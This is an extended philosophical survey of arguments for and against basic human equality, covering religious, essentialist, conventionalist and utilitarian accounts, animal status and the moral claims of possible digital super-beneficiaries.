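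It is hard to say what the property is. If it is a natural property, people could in principle discover it without religion. If it is not, Pojman says, the only reason to think that people have it comes from a wider religious theory. He admits that the failure to identify the property is some evidence against that theory, but thinks that believers with good reasons to accept the rest of it might tolerate the mystery.

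In the "Argument from Grace", people's own worth can differ, but God's love raises those with less worth to the level of those with the most. With the invented scores used earlier, grace would add 50 points to the human who has 40 and 30 to the human who has 60, so that both reach 90. Pojman draws on the Sermon on the Mount, in which God sends sun and rain to good and evil alike. Since God loves all people as his children and commands them to love one another, they owe one another help with basic needs, and rights follow from these commands.

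If the commands alone give people equal rights, however, people could have those rights without having equal worth. Christiano made much the same objection to opacity respect. A believer could answer that God's love itself gives people worth, as some say a parent's love does for a child.

Lipshitz questions this answer. If God loves all humans equally because they are equally lovable, then whatever makes them lovable is the real basis of their equality, and we still have to identify it. If the explanation is God's nature instead, we can ask why that nature is egalitarian and whether being loved, even by God, can give a being moral status. Lipshitz also notes that Jewish tradition includes the ideas that souls come in degrees and that people can be in God's image to a greater or lesser extent, so the image of God is not obviously a binary property, even for believers.

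Pojman considers the objection that anyone willing to assume a doubtful religious doctrine to justify equality might as well assume equality directly. He replies that a bare assumption gives us nothing to say to people who do not share it. This is a fair criticism, but a religious doctrine helps only if there is independent reason to believe it. He does not argue in this essay that God exists, and he accepts that if belief in a God who makes people equal turns out to be irrational, believers should give up the idea of equal worth as a basis for human rights.

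He also allows that other religious accounts would support equality. The Stoics thought that every human contains a part of the divine. Different gods might even have created different races, and all humans would still be equal if the gods were equals and passed their equality on. Such accounts are easy to design, which weakens the case for any of them, because it suggests that people may choose one to fit a belief in equality they already hold.

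### A nature that all humans share

A secular way to include everyone is to say that all humans share a nature, even those who never develop the capacities typical of it. Nobody is more a member of the species than anyone else, so this nature seems to be all-or-nothing. Rahul Kumar defends a version of this view in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human* (2008), a reply to McMahan's book on killing. He claims that how we should treat an individual depends partly on the kind of life that is normal for its species, but not that humans have a higher status than other animals.

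Kumar uses "normal" to describe what belongs to the nature of a kind of thing, even if it is not usual. Most of the seeds in a garden may fail to grow, but it is still the nature of a seed to become a mature plant, and when one does not, we look for something that went wrong. In the same way, a normal human life includes developing the ability to govern oneself by reason, even though some humans never develop it. Kumar thinks this explains why we have a reason to give a human fetus gene therapy to correct a brain defect, but no similar reason to give a dog a therapy that would make it rational. The fetus would gain the capacities it needs for the life appropriate to its kind.

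McMahan objected to such views with the example of a "Superchimp", a chimpanzee that gene therapy has made as intelligent as a ten-year-old child. It seems wrong to treat this animal like any other chimpanzee just because most chimpanzees are less intelligent. Kumar replies that the Superchimp might belong to a new species, although we would have to observe a whole population of Superchimps to be sure. But he denies that people with severe cognitive impairments belong to a different species from other humans, so he would need to explain why a large gain in capacity might change an individual's species when a large shortfall does not.

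McMahan interprets the appeal to a shared nature in two ways. The first is that all humans ought to have a rational nature, and we must give those who lack it the respect they would be due if they had it. He cannot see why facts about some individuals should determine how others ought to be treated, and says species membership would have to perform a kind of "moral alchemy".

Kumar's best answer is to compare the principles of respect to the rules that some consequentialists think we should follow because they have the best results overall, even when breaking one would do a little more good. Kumar suggests that the importance of a self-governed life helps to justify the principles, but that once we have them, they apply to everyone born human. This is a coherent way to extend respect to people who cannot reason. But it does not explain why the principles should cover all humans and no others,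 when including intelligent aliens would serve the same purpose better.

Another possibility is that each species is permitted to favour its own members, as parents may favour their own children. Arneson finds this suggestion in Nozick's work and objects that it would have to be a duty, because people who chose not to use a mere permission to favour humans would do nothing wrong. But then a Martian who would rather save ten ordinary humans than one Martian with dementia would have a duty to save the other Martian. Even if Arneson is wrong about this case, the duty would require humans to treat one another as equals without showing that humans have equal worth from anyone else's point of view.

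On McMahan's second interpretation, every human already has something inside that directs its growth towards rationality. This would make species membership less mysterious, since each individual would have the important property in its own right. The natural place to look for it is in the genes, and McMahan considers three ways in which they might fail to produce a rational mind:

- The genes for normal brain growth may be present, but something blocks them. The individual then has the potential for rationality at first, but seems to lose it once the brain has grown abnormally.
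- The genes may be defective. If they direct the brain to develop powers no greater than those of some animal, they seem to be directing it towards those powers and not towards human reason.
- Some of the genes may be missing altogether. McMahan does not know whether this happens naturally, but scientists could presumably bring it about, and the resulting individual would still be human.

In the last case, a therapy that supplied the missing genes might still make the individual rational. But some possible therapy might do the same for a dog, so this kind of potential does not set humans apart. Counting only humans with working genes as equals has another strange result. A severely impaired person whose genes were blocked would be our equal, but one whose genes were defective would not, even if the second person had greater mental abilities.

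McMahan adds that being directed towards rationality is a matter of degree. A healthy fetus needs only food, shelter and similar support to develop a capacity for reason. We can imagine a second fetus that also needs a simple drug, a third that needs several operations, and so on until one needs an entirely new set of genes for its brain. Each needs a little more outside help than the last, and there is no sharp point at which the potential stops being the fetus's own. If human worth comes from this potential, the variations objection applies to it too, and those who need more help to become rational would start life with less worth.

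## Equality as a commitment people make

Most of the proposals so far look for something in people that makes them equal, and many have failed. Maffettone (2018) points out in *Editors Introduction* that equality is too controversial to treat as an axiom that needs no proof, since axioms are supposed to be self-evident.

On the usual view, people should treat one another as equals because they are equals. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, quoted in Attinger's *Unconditional Basic Equality* (2023), described the reverse view, that people regard others as equals because they wish to treat them that way. Equality would then be more like a promise than a discovery. It would not depend on a hidden fact about people, but they could still have good or bad reasons for committing to it.

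### Sagar's fiction of a human essence

Paul Sagar, the political theorist who criticised Waldron's account, develops a version of this idea in *Basic Equality* (2024). He begins with what he calls "foundationalist" arguments, which try to show that humans matter equally because they share certain features. According to Pablo Gilabert's review of the book, Sagar thinks these arguments fail in one of two ways. Some exclude people by relying on a feature, such as rationality, that not every human has, or has enough of. Others include everyone but don't explain why humans have a special standing, either because the shared feature is morally unimportant or because animals also have it, as with the ability to feel.

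Sagar then asks why so many people believe in equality anyway. Part of his answer is that people tend to divide the world sharply into kinds and suppose that each kind has an essence. Someone who thinks this way will say that a tiger born without stripes is still fully a tiger, because of something inside it.

People have used this habit of mind to portray other groups as lesser humans, or as not human at all, and so to excuse slavery, colonial rule and genocide. But it can also lead people to think that every human has the same essence. This may be why the variations objection surprises many people. If everyone has a human essence, nobody can have more of it than anyone else, and differences in intelligence seem irrelevant.

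The habit does not determine which essences people believe in, so Sagar adds a historical explanation. For much of Western history people took inequality for granted, and in *Basic Equality* he asks how the opposite view came to dominate in less than a century. An important source was the Christian belief that God made all humans in his image and loves them all. Modern thinkers gave this belief a secular form. The belief in equality became dominant after the Second World War, when liberal democracies wanted to show that they were better than fascism, which rejected equality, and communism, which they accused of claiming to support equality without practising it. Movements of workers, women, colonised peoples and sexual minorities also fought for equality.

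In his earlier essay on Waldron, Sagar showed how recent the change is with the example of Hastings Rashdall, a British philosopher and clergyman. Rashdall wrote in the early twentieth century that defending the "higher" races might require sacrificing countless Chinese and black people.

Sagar does not think humans have an essence. He calls the belief in equality a "double fiction" because people act both as if there were a human essence and as if nothing else mattered to anyone's fundamental worth. Legal fictions work in a similar way. Judges know a company is not a human being, but they treat it as a person in law so that it can own property and sign contracts.

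According to Sagar, people have good reason to keep up the fiction of equality because societies that live by it contain less cruelty and injustice. Learning that equality is a fiction need not weaken anyone's commitment to it, since the fiction does not help powerful people exploit others and often hinders them. Sagar wants to reassure people who already believe in equality that they are right to do so. He does not expect to persuade a bigot who is untroubled by cruelty.

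### Whether reducing cruelty requires equality

Sagar's claim about cruelty is partly empirical but hard to test. Many societies that embraced equality after 1945 also became richer and more democratic, which could explain some of the improvement. It is also unclear which societies live by the fiction. Some eighteenth-century slaveholders declared that all men were equal. Sagar could say that they did not live by this belief, but if only societies that treat people well count as living by it, his claim becomes true by definition.

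The appeal to injustice has a different problem. If barring a low-caste man from a profession is unjust only because he is the equal of the people who may enter it, then nobody can defend equality by saying that it prevents this injustice, because that defence already assumes he is their equal.

Cruelty is a better starting point, because torture is bad whether or not the victim and the torturer are equals. But a society could forbid torture and still rank its members, so reducing cruelty might require only a high minimum level of protection for everyone. Sagar could reply that societies which rank their members have rarely protected everyone that well, and that a belief in equality is the safest protection in practice. This is reasonable, but it makes the case for equality depend on how people are likely to behave.

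### Whether people could stop being equals

Gilabert finds Sagar's psychological and historical explanation powerful. He is less convinced by the justification, which he thinks depends on moral relativism, the view that a norm is right for a group if, and because, it fits the group's own values. If one society's deepest values supported equality and another's supported a hereditary caste system, it would be true that all people are equals and also true that they are not, which is a contradiction.

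A relativist can avoid the contradiction by saying that equality is true for one society and false for the other. But then the two societies do not disagree, any more than two people disagree when one is hungry and the other is not. Gilabert objects that in a moral disagreement each side thinks the other is mistaken, even if the other is faithful to its own values.

Sagar also accepts, though Gilabert finds it strange, that people would stop being equals if everyone stopped viewing and treating one another as equals. Similarly, banknotes would stop being money if nobody accepted them, and nobody would have made a mistake. But if everyone, including the slaves, came to accept slavery, most people today would say that everyone had made a terrible mistake. Gilabert holds that people's attitudes ought to reflect their equality but do not create it.

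Sagar could soften this consequence by distinguishing the people who hold a value from the people it covers. Those who oppose cruelty can condemn it even in a society where nobody else does. Sagar could then say, correctly, that only equality as a social status, the standing people actually give one another, would disappear. But this leaves open whether people ought to have that standing. If the answer depends only on the values of whoever is judging, Gilabert's objection about disagreement remains.

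Gilabert prefers objectivism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. He also thinks it is too soon to give up on foundationalist arguments, because philosophers began working on them only recently. But objectivism alone cannot establish equality, since it might be objectively true that people have unequal worth.

An objectivist could also accept much of Sagar's argument. If cruelty is objectively bad and a belief in equality reduces it, people have a reason to maintain the belief whatever their society values. This removes the relativism, but it still provides only a reason to treat people as equals, not evidence that they are.

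### Equality as a useful rule

Without its relativism, Sagar's argument resembles what Arneson calls "pragmatic deflation", the practical proposal from the discussion of the sceptical view. That proposal gives up the idea that people are fundamentally equal but keeps equal treatment as a useful rule, because people judge one another's capacities badly and with prejudice.

Unreliable judgement is a much weaker reason for equal treatment when the difference in capacity is large. In an invented example, assessors score two people separately, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the true scores are 60 and 65, the assessors will put the two people in the wrong order about 41 per cent of the time, so the ranking is almost useless. If the true scores are 40 and 90, they will get the order wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

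Arneson has similar doubts. On a Lockean view of rights, he says, his right to live as he chooses should count for as much as anyone else's, even though nobody disputes that he is less intelligent and less disposed to be moral than many others. He also considers the "Priority View", on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. On this view, if he is badly off, helping him is more urgent than helping someone well off who is far more intelligent. Neither judgement depends on being unsure who is more capable. Arneson thinks the strategy is worth exploring, but expects it would change what people believe about equality, not just explain why they believe it.

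Sagar's argument avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on ignorance. Even an accurate ranking could encourage those at the top to mistreat those at the bottom. But the benefits of a practice do not always give people a reason to follow it in a particular case. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers might secretly choose the more capable one without making society any crueller. If the swimmers really are equals, the other one can complain that her claim to rescue was just as strong, but it is hard to say what the lifeguard did wrong if equality is only a helpful fiction.

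### Phillips's refusal to give reasons

Anne Phillips, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, thinks it is a mistake to justify equality at all. As David Livingstone Smith explains in a review of her book *Unconditional Equals* (2021), she thinks modern European thinkers excluded people from the ideal of equality from the start. They made equality conditional on character, temperament, rationality and intelligence, and then judged that women, the poor and colonised peoples did not qualify. Phillips therefore rejects the familiar story that these thinkers came up with the ideal and later generations gradually extended it to everyone.

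Phillips thinks that even generous reasons for equality carry this danger. In an interview with Pearson, *Equality has Always Been Conditional on Being a Particular Kind of Human*, she gives the examples of dignity and a capacity for a sense of justice. If equality depends on such qualities, people have an excuse to exclude anyone who seems to lack them.

Phillips instead describes equality as a commitment people make to regard others as equals, and a claim they make on those who refuse to regard them that way. In *Asserting one's humanity* (2018), she discusses the Greensboro sit-ins, in which black protesters ordered food at a lunch counter that served only white people. The political theorist Moya Lloyd had argued that the protesters simply acted as equals, rather than arguing from what all humans have in common, and so exposed whatever prevented others from hearing their order as an ordinary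 one. Phillips finds this compelling and admits that her own earlier account made claims to equality sound too much like logical deductions.

In her view, the commitment matters most when people behave badly. She recalls that support for Syrian and Iraqi refugees in Germany was at risk of disappearing after some were accused of sexually assaulting women. She also mentions how widely people accept the torture of terrorists. Regarding such people as equals rules out treating them as beneath consideration, but it does not require liking them or overlooking what they have done. This is demanding in wartime or after a terrible crime, though it does not settle whether a rescuer should save Schweitzer or toss a coin.

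The history Phillips describes is a good reason to distrust conditions for equal standing, especially when powerful people decide who meets them, but it does not show that every condition is unfair. Phillips seems to keep one herself. Discussing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, she tells Pearson that people are of equal standing simply by virtue of being human. When Pearson asks about robots that might have conscious awareness, Phillips answers that humans owe animals a lot of consideration and that she would want to say something similar about artificial intelligence, but not because either resembles humans. Arneson's slime-like aliens could ask why the commitment to equality covers only humans, and Phillips would find it hard to answer without giving the kind of reason she rejects.

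In a review of Phillips's book, quoted by Attinger, Sagar asks why people should make this commitment and what they should say to others who do not. Phillips does not expect to win over active opponents of equality, and Sagar does not expect to convince bigots either. But Sagar's appeal to cruelty gives believers in equality a response to their own doubts. Attinger, drawing on a later essay by Arneson, adds that if equality depends only on a wish for equal relationships, people who lose that wish no longer have a reason to treat others as equals.

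Andrew Reid, another political theorist, suggested a compromise. He would ask what makes equal treatment important to people, rather than what makes them worthy of it, as philosophers usually do. Phillips replies that whatever characteristic is offered as a reason, many people will not have enough of it. This seems too quick, because being hurt by contempt takes no special ability, and people who do badly on intelligence tests may suffer from it more than most.

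### Starting from the wrong of treating people as inferior

Sangiovanni (2017), in *Humanity without Dignity*, builds a theory of equality around this kind of vulnerability. He asks when and why it is wrong to treat someone as inferior, and rejects the view that people have dignity because of capacities such as reason and love. Taraborrelli (2018) compares his approach to the Copernican revolution because it starts from the wrongness of treating people as inferior and derives equality from that.

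As Sagar summarises Sangiovanni's argument, humans are social beings who cannot live well without a stable sense of self. Other people can damage it, for example by exposing what someone needs to keep private. Sangiovanni calls this kind of wrong "cruelty". According to Galeotti (2018), he defines it as the unauthorised and wrongful use of someone's vulnerability to attack or obliterate their capacity to develop and maintain an integral sense of self.

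Sangiovanni lists five typical ways of being cruel in this sense: dehumanising people, infantilising them, treating them as objects, using them as instruments and stigmatising them. A manager who scolds a competent employee like a small child in front of her colleagues infantilises her. We can see that this is wrong without measuring her capacities or comparing them with the manager's.

Sangiovanni argues that everyone has a duty not to be cruel, and that people fulfil it partly by showing one another opacity respect. Those who do so treat one another as equals. He bases human rights on the same idea. According to Karp (2018), Sangiovanni's *Humanity Without Dignity* replaces dignity with each person's fundamental moral right not to be treated as inferior.

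Sagar doubts that this avoids the variations objection, because people also differ in how vulnerable they are. Sangiovanni accepts that they do, and Sagar suspects that opacity respect has to explain why people are still equals. But Sangiovanni says little about the grounds for opacity respect and credits Carter with working them out. Sagar considers Carter's theory too complicated to be the basis of an everyday belief, and suggests that a history of the belief would help, which his own book later provided.

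Variation may be less of a threat here than Sagar suggests. It is wrong to push either a strong man or a frail one. Pushing the frail man may be worse because he is more likely to be hurt, but nobody would infer that he has a higher moral status. Similarly, humiliating someone with a fragile sense of self may be worse, but this would not make her worth more than other people. Differences in vulnerability can affect how much harm an act does without affecting how much the victim matters.

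It is less clear that treating people as inferior is always cruel. In the late nineteenth century, Pope Leo XIII taught that God had appointed orders in society that differed in dignity, rights and power, and that a wife should obey her husband as a companion, not a servant. Many people who accepted such teachings presumably thought that a settled place in the hierarchy gave them a secure sense of who they were. Sangiovanni could reply that the hierarchy harmed women even if they accepted it, by limiting what they could imagine for themselves. That is often plausible, but the argument succeeds only if it is true of every hierarchy. Sangiovanni also cannot call a harmless hierarchy wrong simply because it ranks equals, since he is trying to explain why people are equals.

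A person can also be treated unequally without knowing it. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a painkiller for two patients in equal pain. She gives it to the more intelligent one because she thinks his pain matters more, and politely tells the other there is none left. The second patient never learns the reason, and her sense of self is as secure as before. The doctor has still given her pain less weight than his, and a rule against cruelty, as Sangiovanni defines it, does not explain why that is wrong.

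## Equal consideration of interests without levels of status

Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests requires people to give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. A doctor who gives the painkiller to the more intelligent patient violates this principle by giving one pain more weight than another that is just as bad. Singer can therefore explain what is wrong with the doctor's choice without first showing that the two patients have equal worth. Singer's *Practical Ethics* (2011) compares the principle to a pair of scales, which tip towards the stronger interest, or towards several interests that together outweigh a single one, no matter whose they are.

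Singer agrees with the sceptics that humans differ in every capacity that might matter. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1986) argues that equality is a prescription for how to treat people rather than a description of them. Phillips might agree, but Singer also gives a reason for the principle. Suppose a man finds a tree full of fruit and has to decide whether to share the fruit. If he considers only himself, only his own hunger matters. To think ethically, he has to imagine himself in the place of other hungry people, and then he can no longer give his own preferences extra weight just because they are his.

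This rules out favouring oneself but does not obviously rule out favouring the intelligent. A man of modest intelligence could sincerely believe that cleverer people's pain matters more than his own. Singer accepts that other impartial ideals exist, such as individual rights, but replies that anyone who wants to go beyond weighing preferences needs a further argument. So he puts the burden of proof on those who would rank people, but does not prove them wrong.

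Singer rejects one of the four conflicting claims about equality, that having more of a capacity confers more status. He considers sentience, the ability to suffer or enjoy things, the important capacity. A stone has no interest in whether a schoolboy kicks it down the road, because nothing can be better or worse for it. A mouse has an interest in avoiding torment because it can suffer. A being's interests count according to their strength. A more sensitive animal may feel worse pain from the same injury, but it has no higher status that gives its pain extra weight.

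The line between sentient and non-sentient beings also matters less than a threshold for personhood. If sentience fades gradually, a creature just above the line has only very weak interests, so excluding it by mistake would do little harm.

Singer tests the principle of equal consideration on an imaginary society that ranks people by intelligence test. Those who score above 125 own slaves, those between 100 and 125 are free but may not own slaves, and those below 100 are slaves. Because this society ranks individuals, showing that the races do not differ in average intelligence would be no objection to it. Equal consideration rules it out because people with low scores have as strong an interest as anyone in avoiding pain, looking after their children, enjoying friendships and running their own lives, and slavery harms them far more than it benefits their owners. But if the owners somehow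 gained more than the slaves lost, the principle alone would not rule out slavery.

### Equal weight and equal outcomes

Equal consideration can require unequal treatment. Singer imagines having only two shots of morphine and finding two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. Even the second shot would relieve more pain in the woman with the crushed leg than a single shot would in the other victim, so she should get both. This leaves their levels of pain closer than if each had received one shot.

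In another case, one victim has already lost a leg and may lose a toe from her remaining foot, while another may lose a leg. There are supplies to treat only one of them. Saving the leg does more good, so the principle favours the victim who is already better off and widens the gap between them.

Persson (1993), in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*, finds it strange that equal consideration of interests, as a principle of equality, should favour whichever of two people would gain slightly more when only one can be helped, even if she is already much better off. Persson argues that nobody deserves a better life than anyone else, because everything people do results in the end from genes and circumstances they did not choose. He infers that justice requires everyone, including chimpanzees and gorillas, to have equally good lives as far as possible. This inference assumes that only desert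 could make it just for some to live better lives than others, which he admits he cannot prove. He also thinks benevolence can sometimes outweigh justice, since otherwise it would be just as good to achieve equality by making the better off miserable.

Persson's complaint is about how well people's lives go, not how much their interests count. Parfit (1997) distinguishes the belief that everyone's interests should have equal weight from the belief that people should be equally well off. Someone who believes in equal worth can consistently save the leg, because she gives each victim's injury its full weight and one injury is worse.

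### Toothache and arithmetic

The principle also applies to animals, and Arneson uses toothache to show how far this departs from common opinion. If a rat and a child have equally painful toothaches, their pain counts the same. If someone had to cause one of the toothaches and the rat's would be slightly worse, the principle implies that he should choose the child's. A real toothache might also keep the child out of school and worry her parents, and the principle would count these effects too. But in Arneson's example only the pain differs, and most people would still spare the child. Singer thinks common sense is a poor guide here.

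Equal consideration of interests allows people to favour humans when human interests are richer. There may be good reason to spend money on a school rather than on a rat, because a child can benefit from learning arithmetic and a rat cannot. Arneson points out that comparing interests is harder than it looks. A dog that dies loses future experiences of smelling and chasing, which may be more complex than any a human gets from those activities, and it is unclear how to compare them with a child's interest in jigsaw puzzles.

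A more serious problem, he thinks, is that if richer interests give humans stronger claims than baboons, they should also give a creative genius stronger claims than an ordinary person. Singer's view would then make people unequal because of their interests, which is similar to the ranking by ability that it seemed to avoid.

How much inequality returns depends on what makes a life go well. Suppose a charity can pay for one person to take a year off work, and its only aim is to benefit that person. A supermarket cashier would enjoy the year slightly more than a gifted physicist would, but the physicist would probably make an important discovery. The cashier has the stronger claim if only pleasure makes a life better, but the physicist does if great intellectual achievements contribute far more to a life than pleasure does. On the second theory, someone who could never make a discovery would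 have the weaker claim in nearly every case of this kind. Arneson describes these two theories as opposite ends of a scale, with utilitarianism becoming more elitist as it moves towards the second.

Even the elitist version differs from the view that worth varies with capacity. In the earlier example of two people with headaches, the weighted view implied that the more capable person should get the only painkiller, although the other would suffer for twice as long. Singer's principle implies that the person with the longer headache should get it, because intelligence does not make an hour of pain worse. Ability affects a person's claims only if it changes how much she stands to gain or lose.

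Equal consideration of interests will be enough for some believers in equality. Others hold that two people have equally strong claims to rescue even if one has a much richer life ahead of her, and equal consideration does not support that view.

### Favouring the worse off

One way to protect people who gain less from resources is to adopt the Priority View, Parfit's name for giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off. If two people would enjoy an ice cream equally, the one with the much worse life should get it. The extra weight also reduces the advantage of people with rich interests, since many of them are already well off.

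Arneson argues that utilitarianism does not need a theory of human equality but the Priority View does. A utilitarian who knows that a policy will produce gains of 5, 3 and 2 can add them up to 10 without knowing whether one being receives them all or three beings receive one each. Under the Priority View, it matters who receives them, because the value of each gain depends on how well the recipient's life is already going. The only fact about a person that can change the value of her gains is her level of well-being, so the view treats all persons as equals. Its defenders therefore have to explain why intelligence and other differences between persons are irrelevant, and which beings the view covers.

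It is difficult to decide which beings the Priority View should cover. Suppose it covers both people and mice, and the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being. In invented units, a person is at 50 and a mouse is at 2. Raising the person to 51 adds about 0.07 to the total value, while raising the mouse to 3 adds about 0.32, so a benefit to the mouse matters about four and a half times as much as an equal benefit to the person. Arneson finds the Priority View plausible for choices among humans, or among bonobos, but not for choices between persons and animals whose lives go less well because they have less capacity for well-being.

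To avoid this result, McMahan once suggested that we judge how unfortunate someone is by comparing her well-being with what her own highest capacities make possible, or once made possible. Arneson discusses this suggestion at length. On this view, being unable to read Tolstoy does not make a rhinoceros unfortunate. But if an accident reduced the philosopher Bertrand Russell to the mental level of someone born with a severe cognitive disability, he would have suffered a greater misfortune than that person.

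Arneson replies with an example of three young adults. One is poor and has little intelligence or charm. Another is poor but has plenty of both. The third is rich and was once extraordinarily gifted, but an accident has left her with ordinary abilities. She can still expect as good a life as the second person and a better one than the first. Yet she has fallen furthest below her potential, so McMahan's account implies taxing the other two to help her. The account was meant to stop animals from taking priority over humans, but it also implies that gifted humans have a right to better lives.

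One could instead apply the Priority View to all sentient beings and accept that mice often take priority over humans. The view would then need no special theory of human equality. Arneson's claim that it does need one therefore assumes that we reject priority for mice, as most people would. Arneson first objects that utilitarianism has only a weak ideal of equality. He ends by suggesting that this weakness becomes a strength if no stronger ideal is coherent, although he does not think this outweighs every other objection to utilitarianism.

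### A dog in a lifeboat

The philosopher David DeGrazia develops a similar approach, the Interests Model. On this model, all sentient beings have moral status because they have interests, and there are no levels of status among them. He contrasts it with the Respect Model, on which animals matter but persons matter more and are almost inviolable.

DeGrazia claims four advantages for the Interests Model. It explains why cruelty to animals wrongs the animals themselves, though he grants that the Respect Model does too. It does not rely on intuitions that humans may hold because they favor humans. It does not give an inferior status to humans who are not persons, such as infants. And it would not place people below beings with far greater powers, which he argues the Respect Model may have to do.

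Equal consideration has less of an advantage in the case of infants than it seems to. Their pain counts as much as an adult's, but they may have a weaker interest in staying alive. Singer notes that some philosophers think killing is wrong largely because people are aware of their own future and have desires about it. If that were the only reason, killing a human infant would be less serious than killing some adult mammals, which would reassure few people who worry about the status of infants.

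The model's main challenge is to explain why humans should often come before animals. DeGrazia imagines four people and a dog in a sinking lifeboat. All five will drown unless somebody throws one overboard. Nearly everyone agrees that it should be the dog, including people who campaign for animals. DeGrazia explains that a person typically loses more by dying than a dog does, so we can favour the people without giving them a higher status. In another case, rats that carry a dangerous disease have got into a house where small children live, and the parent cannot safely remove the rats. Here the threat from the rats also matters.

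The explanation of the lifeboat case is plausible, but it also applies to humans. A fifth person could take the dog's place, with a few unhappy years left when the other four have decades of happy life ahead. If the dog should go overboard because it has least to lose, it seems that this person should too. Defenders of the equal wrongness thesis would resist this. The model's implications for someone with an intellectual disability are less clear. She may enjoy her friends and her life as much as anybody, so whether she has less to lose depends on whether a good life requires more than enjoyment.

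A being's capacities can also affect how others should treat it without affecting how much it counts. DeGrazia can take his dog to the vet against its will and stop his young daughter from drinking alcohol, but overruling a competent adult for her own good would raise a serious objection. The adult can make autonomous decisions, while the child cannot yet and the dog never will. DeGrazia is inclined to think that such differences can explain every case in which persons should come first, but he considers the question wide open.

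### Kagan's case for ranks

*For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan's overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), calls views like Singer's and DeGrazia's "unitarian" because they recognise only one moral status. Kagan defends a hierarchy in which animals count for far more than people usually admit, but for less than persons do. If a rat had a fifth of a person's status, for instance, its toothache might matter a fifth as much as a child's equally painful one.

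Kagan argues that the features that give beings moral standing come in degrees, and that unless something prevents it, we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more. He also argues that a hierarchy of status avoids implausible results in particular cases. For example, under the Priority View, which gives priority to the worse off, we should help animals first if they have the same status as people and much lower well-being. Kagan thinks the best response is to give animals a lower status.

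This brings back the variations objection, which Kagan calls "the problem of normal variation". Kagan first responds that the differences among ordinary adults are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so people can ignore them in practice. He finds this response mostly satisfying, but it leaves people slightly unequal, and he knows that many readers will want more.

For them he suggests a theory with only a few levels of status. He asks which moral rules would be best for agents with our actual limitations, an approach he calls "practical realism". People could not apply a rule with a hundred levels, because they would keep assigning beings to the wrong level. They could manage perhaps half a dozen, with one for persons and a few for broad groups of animals. They would usually assign an animal to a level by its species. All ordinary adults would then have the same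 status even though their capacities differ.

There would be exceptions when a difference was obvious. If a vitamin enabled a golden retriever to write poetry and discuss its plans for next summer, the dog should have the status of a person. Kagan accepts that some humans with very severe cognitive impairments might have a lower status than other people. He thinks the fact that they could have been persons raises their status somewhat, and that people may be psychologically unable to follow a rule that treats these humans like animals with similar minds.

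If the correct moral rules are those that would work best for agents like us, and these rules give all ordinary adults the same status, then ordinary adults really have that status, and the proposal doesn't ask us to pretend that they do. Their equality still depends on people's limitations. Kagan says that the number of levels is partly an empirical matter and could be higher if people turned out to be better judges than he expects. He thinks that even with two or three times as many levels, ordinary adults would almost certainly share one. But an instrument that measured capacities cheaply and accurately would make it much easier to apply a rule that divided them.

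Practical realism could also support Singer's view. If people were so bad at comparing minds that any ranking did more harm than good, the best rules would give every sentient being the same status. Kagan thinks this is too pessimistic, since people can at least tell persons from fish.

### Beings that gain more from everything

Robert Nozick's "utility monster" objection to utilitarianism also tests equal consideration. He imagined a creature that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Producing the greatest total would require sacrificing everyone to the monster. It wins every conflict because it always has more at stake, not because it has a higher status than anyone else. Its small pleasures count no more than equally small human pleasures.

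Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that future technology could make such beings real. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and distinguish it from a "super-patient", a being with superhuman moral status. Someone who rejects levels of status can deny that super-patients are possible. Super-beneficiaries are harder to rule out, because a computer system with experiences or desires might exceed humans on any of the main theories of well-being.

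| Theory of well-being | What makes a life go well | How a digital mind might do better |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and freedom from pain | It could run thousands of times faster than a brain, or feel more intense pleasure without growing bored |
| Preference satisfaction | Getting what one wants | It could have desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist |
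| Objective list | Goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement | It could know more, keep more friends and complete more ambitious projects |

Shulman and Bostrom support the idea of more intense pleasure by pointing out that an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal brings a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Designers of an artificial mind would not have to copy this imbalance.

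*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also includes the speed at which digital minds could multiply among the reasons they could be super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses how much an individual can gain with how many individuals there are. A being is a super-beneficiary because of what it can gain as an individual, while a large population can outweigh humanity even if each member gains no more than a human would. People already accept that the interests of a million strangers can outweigh their own, and this does not suggest that any stranger is worth more than they are. Losing to a single being in every conflict is harder to reconcile with the idea that everyone counts equally.

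Digital minds could gain far more than humans from the same resources just because they need less energy to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. If the months are equally good, equal consideration of interests requires giving the energy to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should transfer all resources to them and let humanity die out when humans are no longer useful.

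The Priority View softens this conclusion only slightly. Suppose one human and one super-beneficiary share a fixed stock of resources, the super-beneficiary gets 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit, and moral value is again the square root of well-being. The best division gives the human about 0.1 per cent of the resources and leaves the super-beneficiary a million times better off. With 1,000 super-beneficiaries, the human's share falls to about 0.0001 per cent. A version that gave much more weight to the worse off would give the human more, but it would also increase the mouse's advantage over the person in the earlier example.

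A unitarian could instead appeal to rights. As Kagan points out, someone who gives every being the same status need not be a utilitarian, and could hold that nobody may harm an innocent being even to produce more good. This would forbid killing humans to feed the monster. But mice would have the same right, so it would also forbid killing a mouse to save several people. Giving the right only to persons would avoid this, but it would draw a line between persons and animals, and the equality problem would return.

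Rights against harm also leave open how to divide public resources. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income meant to offset unemployment caused by advanced AI. If rapidly multiplying digital minds had an equal claim to it, equal payments might soon fall below what a human needs to survive. Dividing the money according to benefit would be no better for humans, because the sum that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

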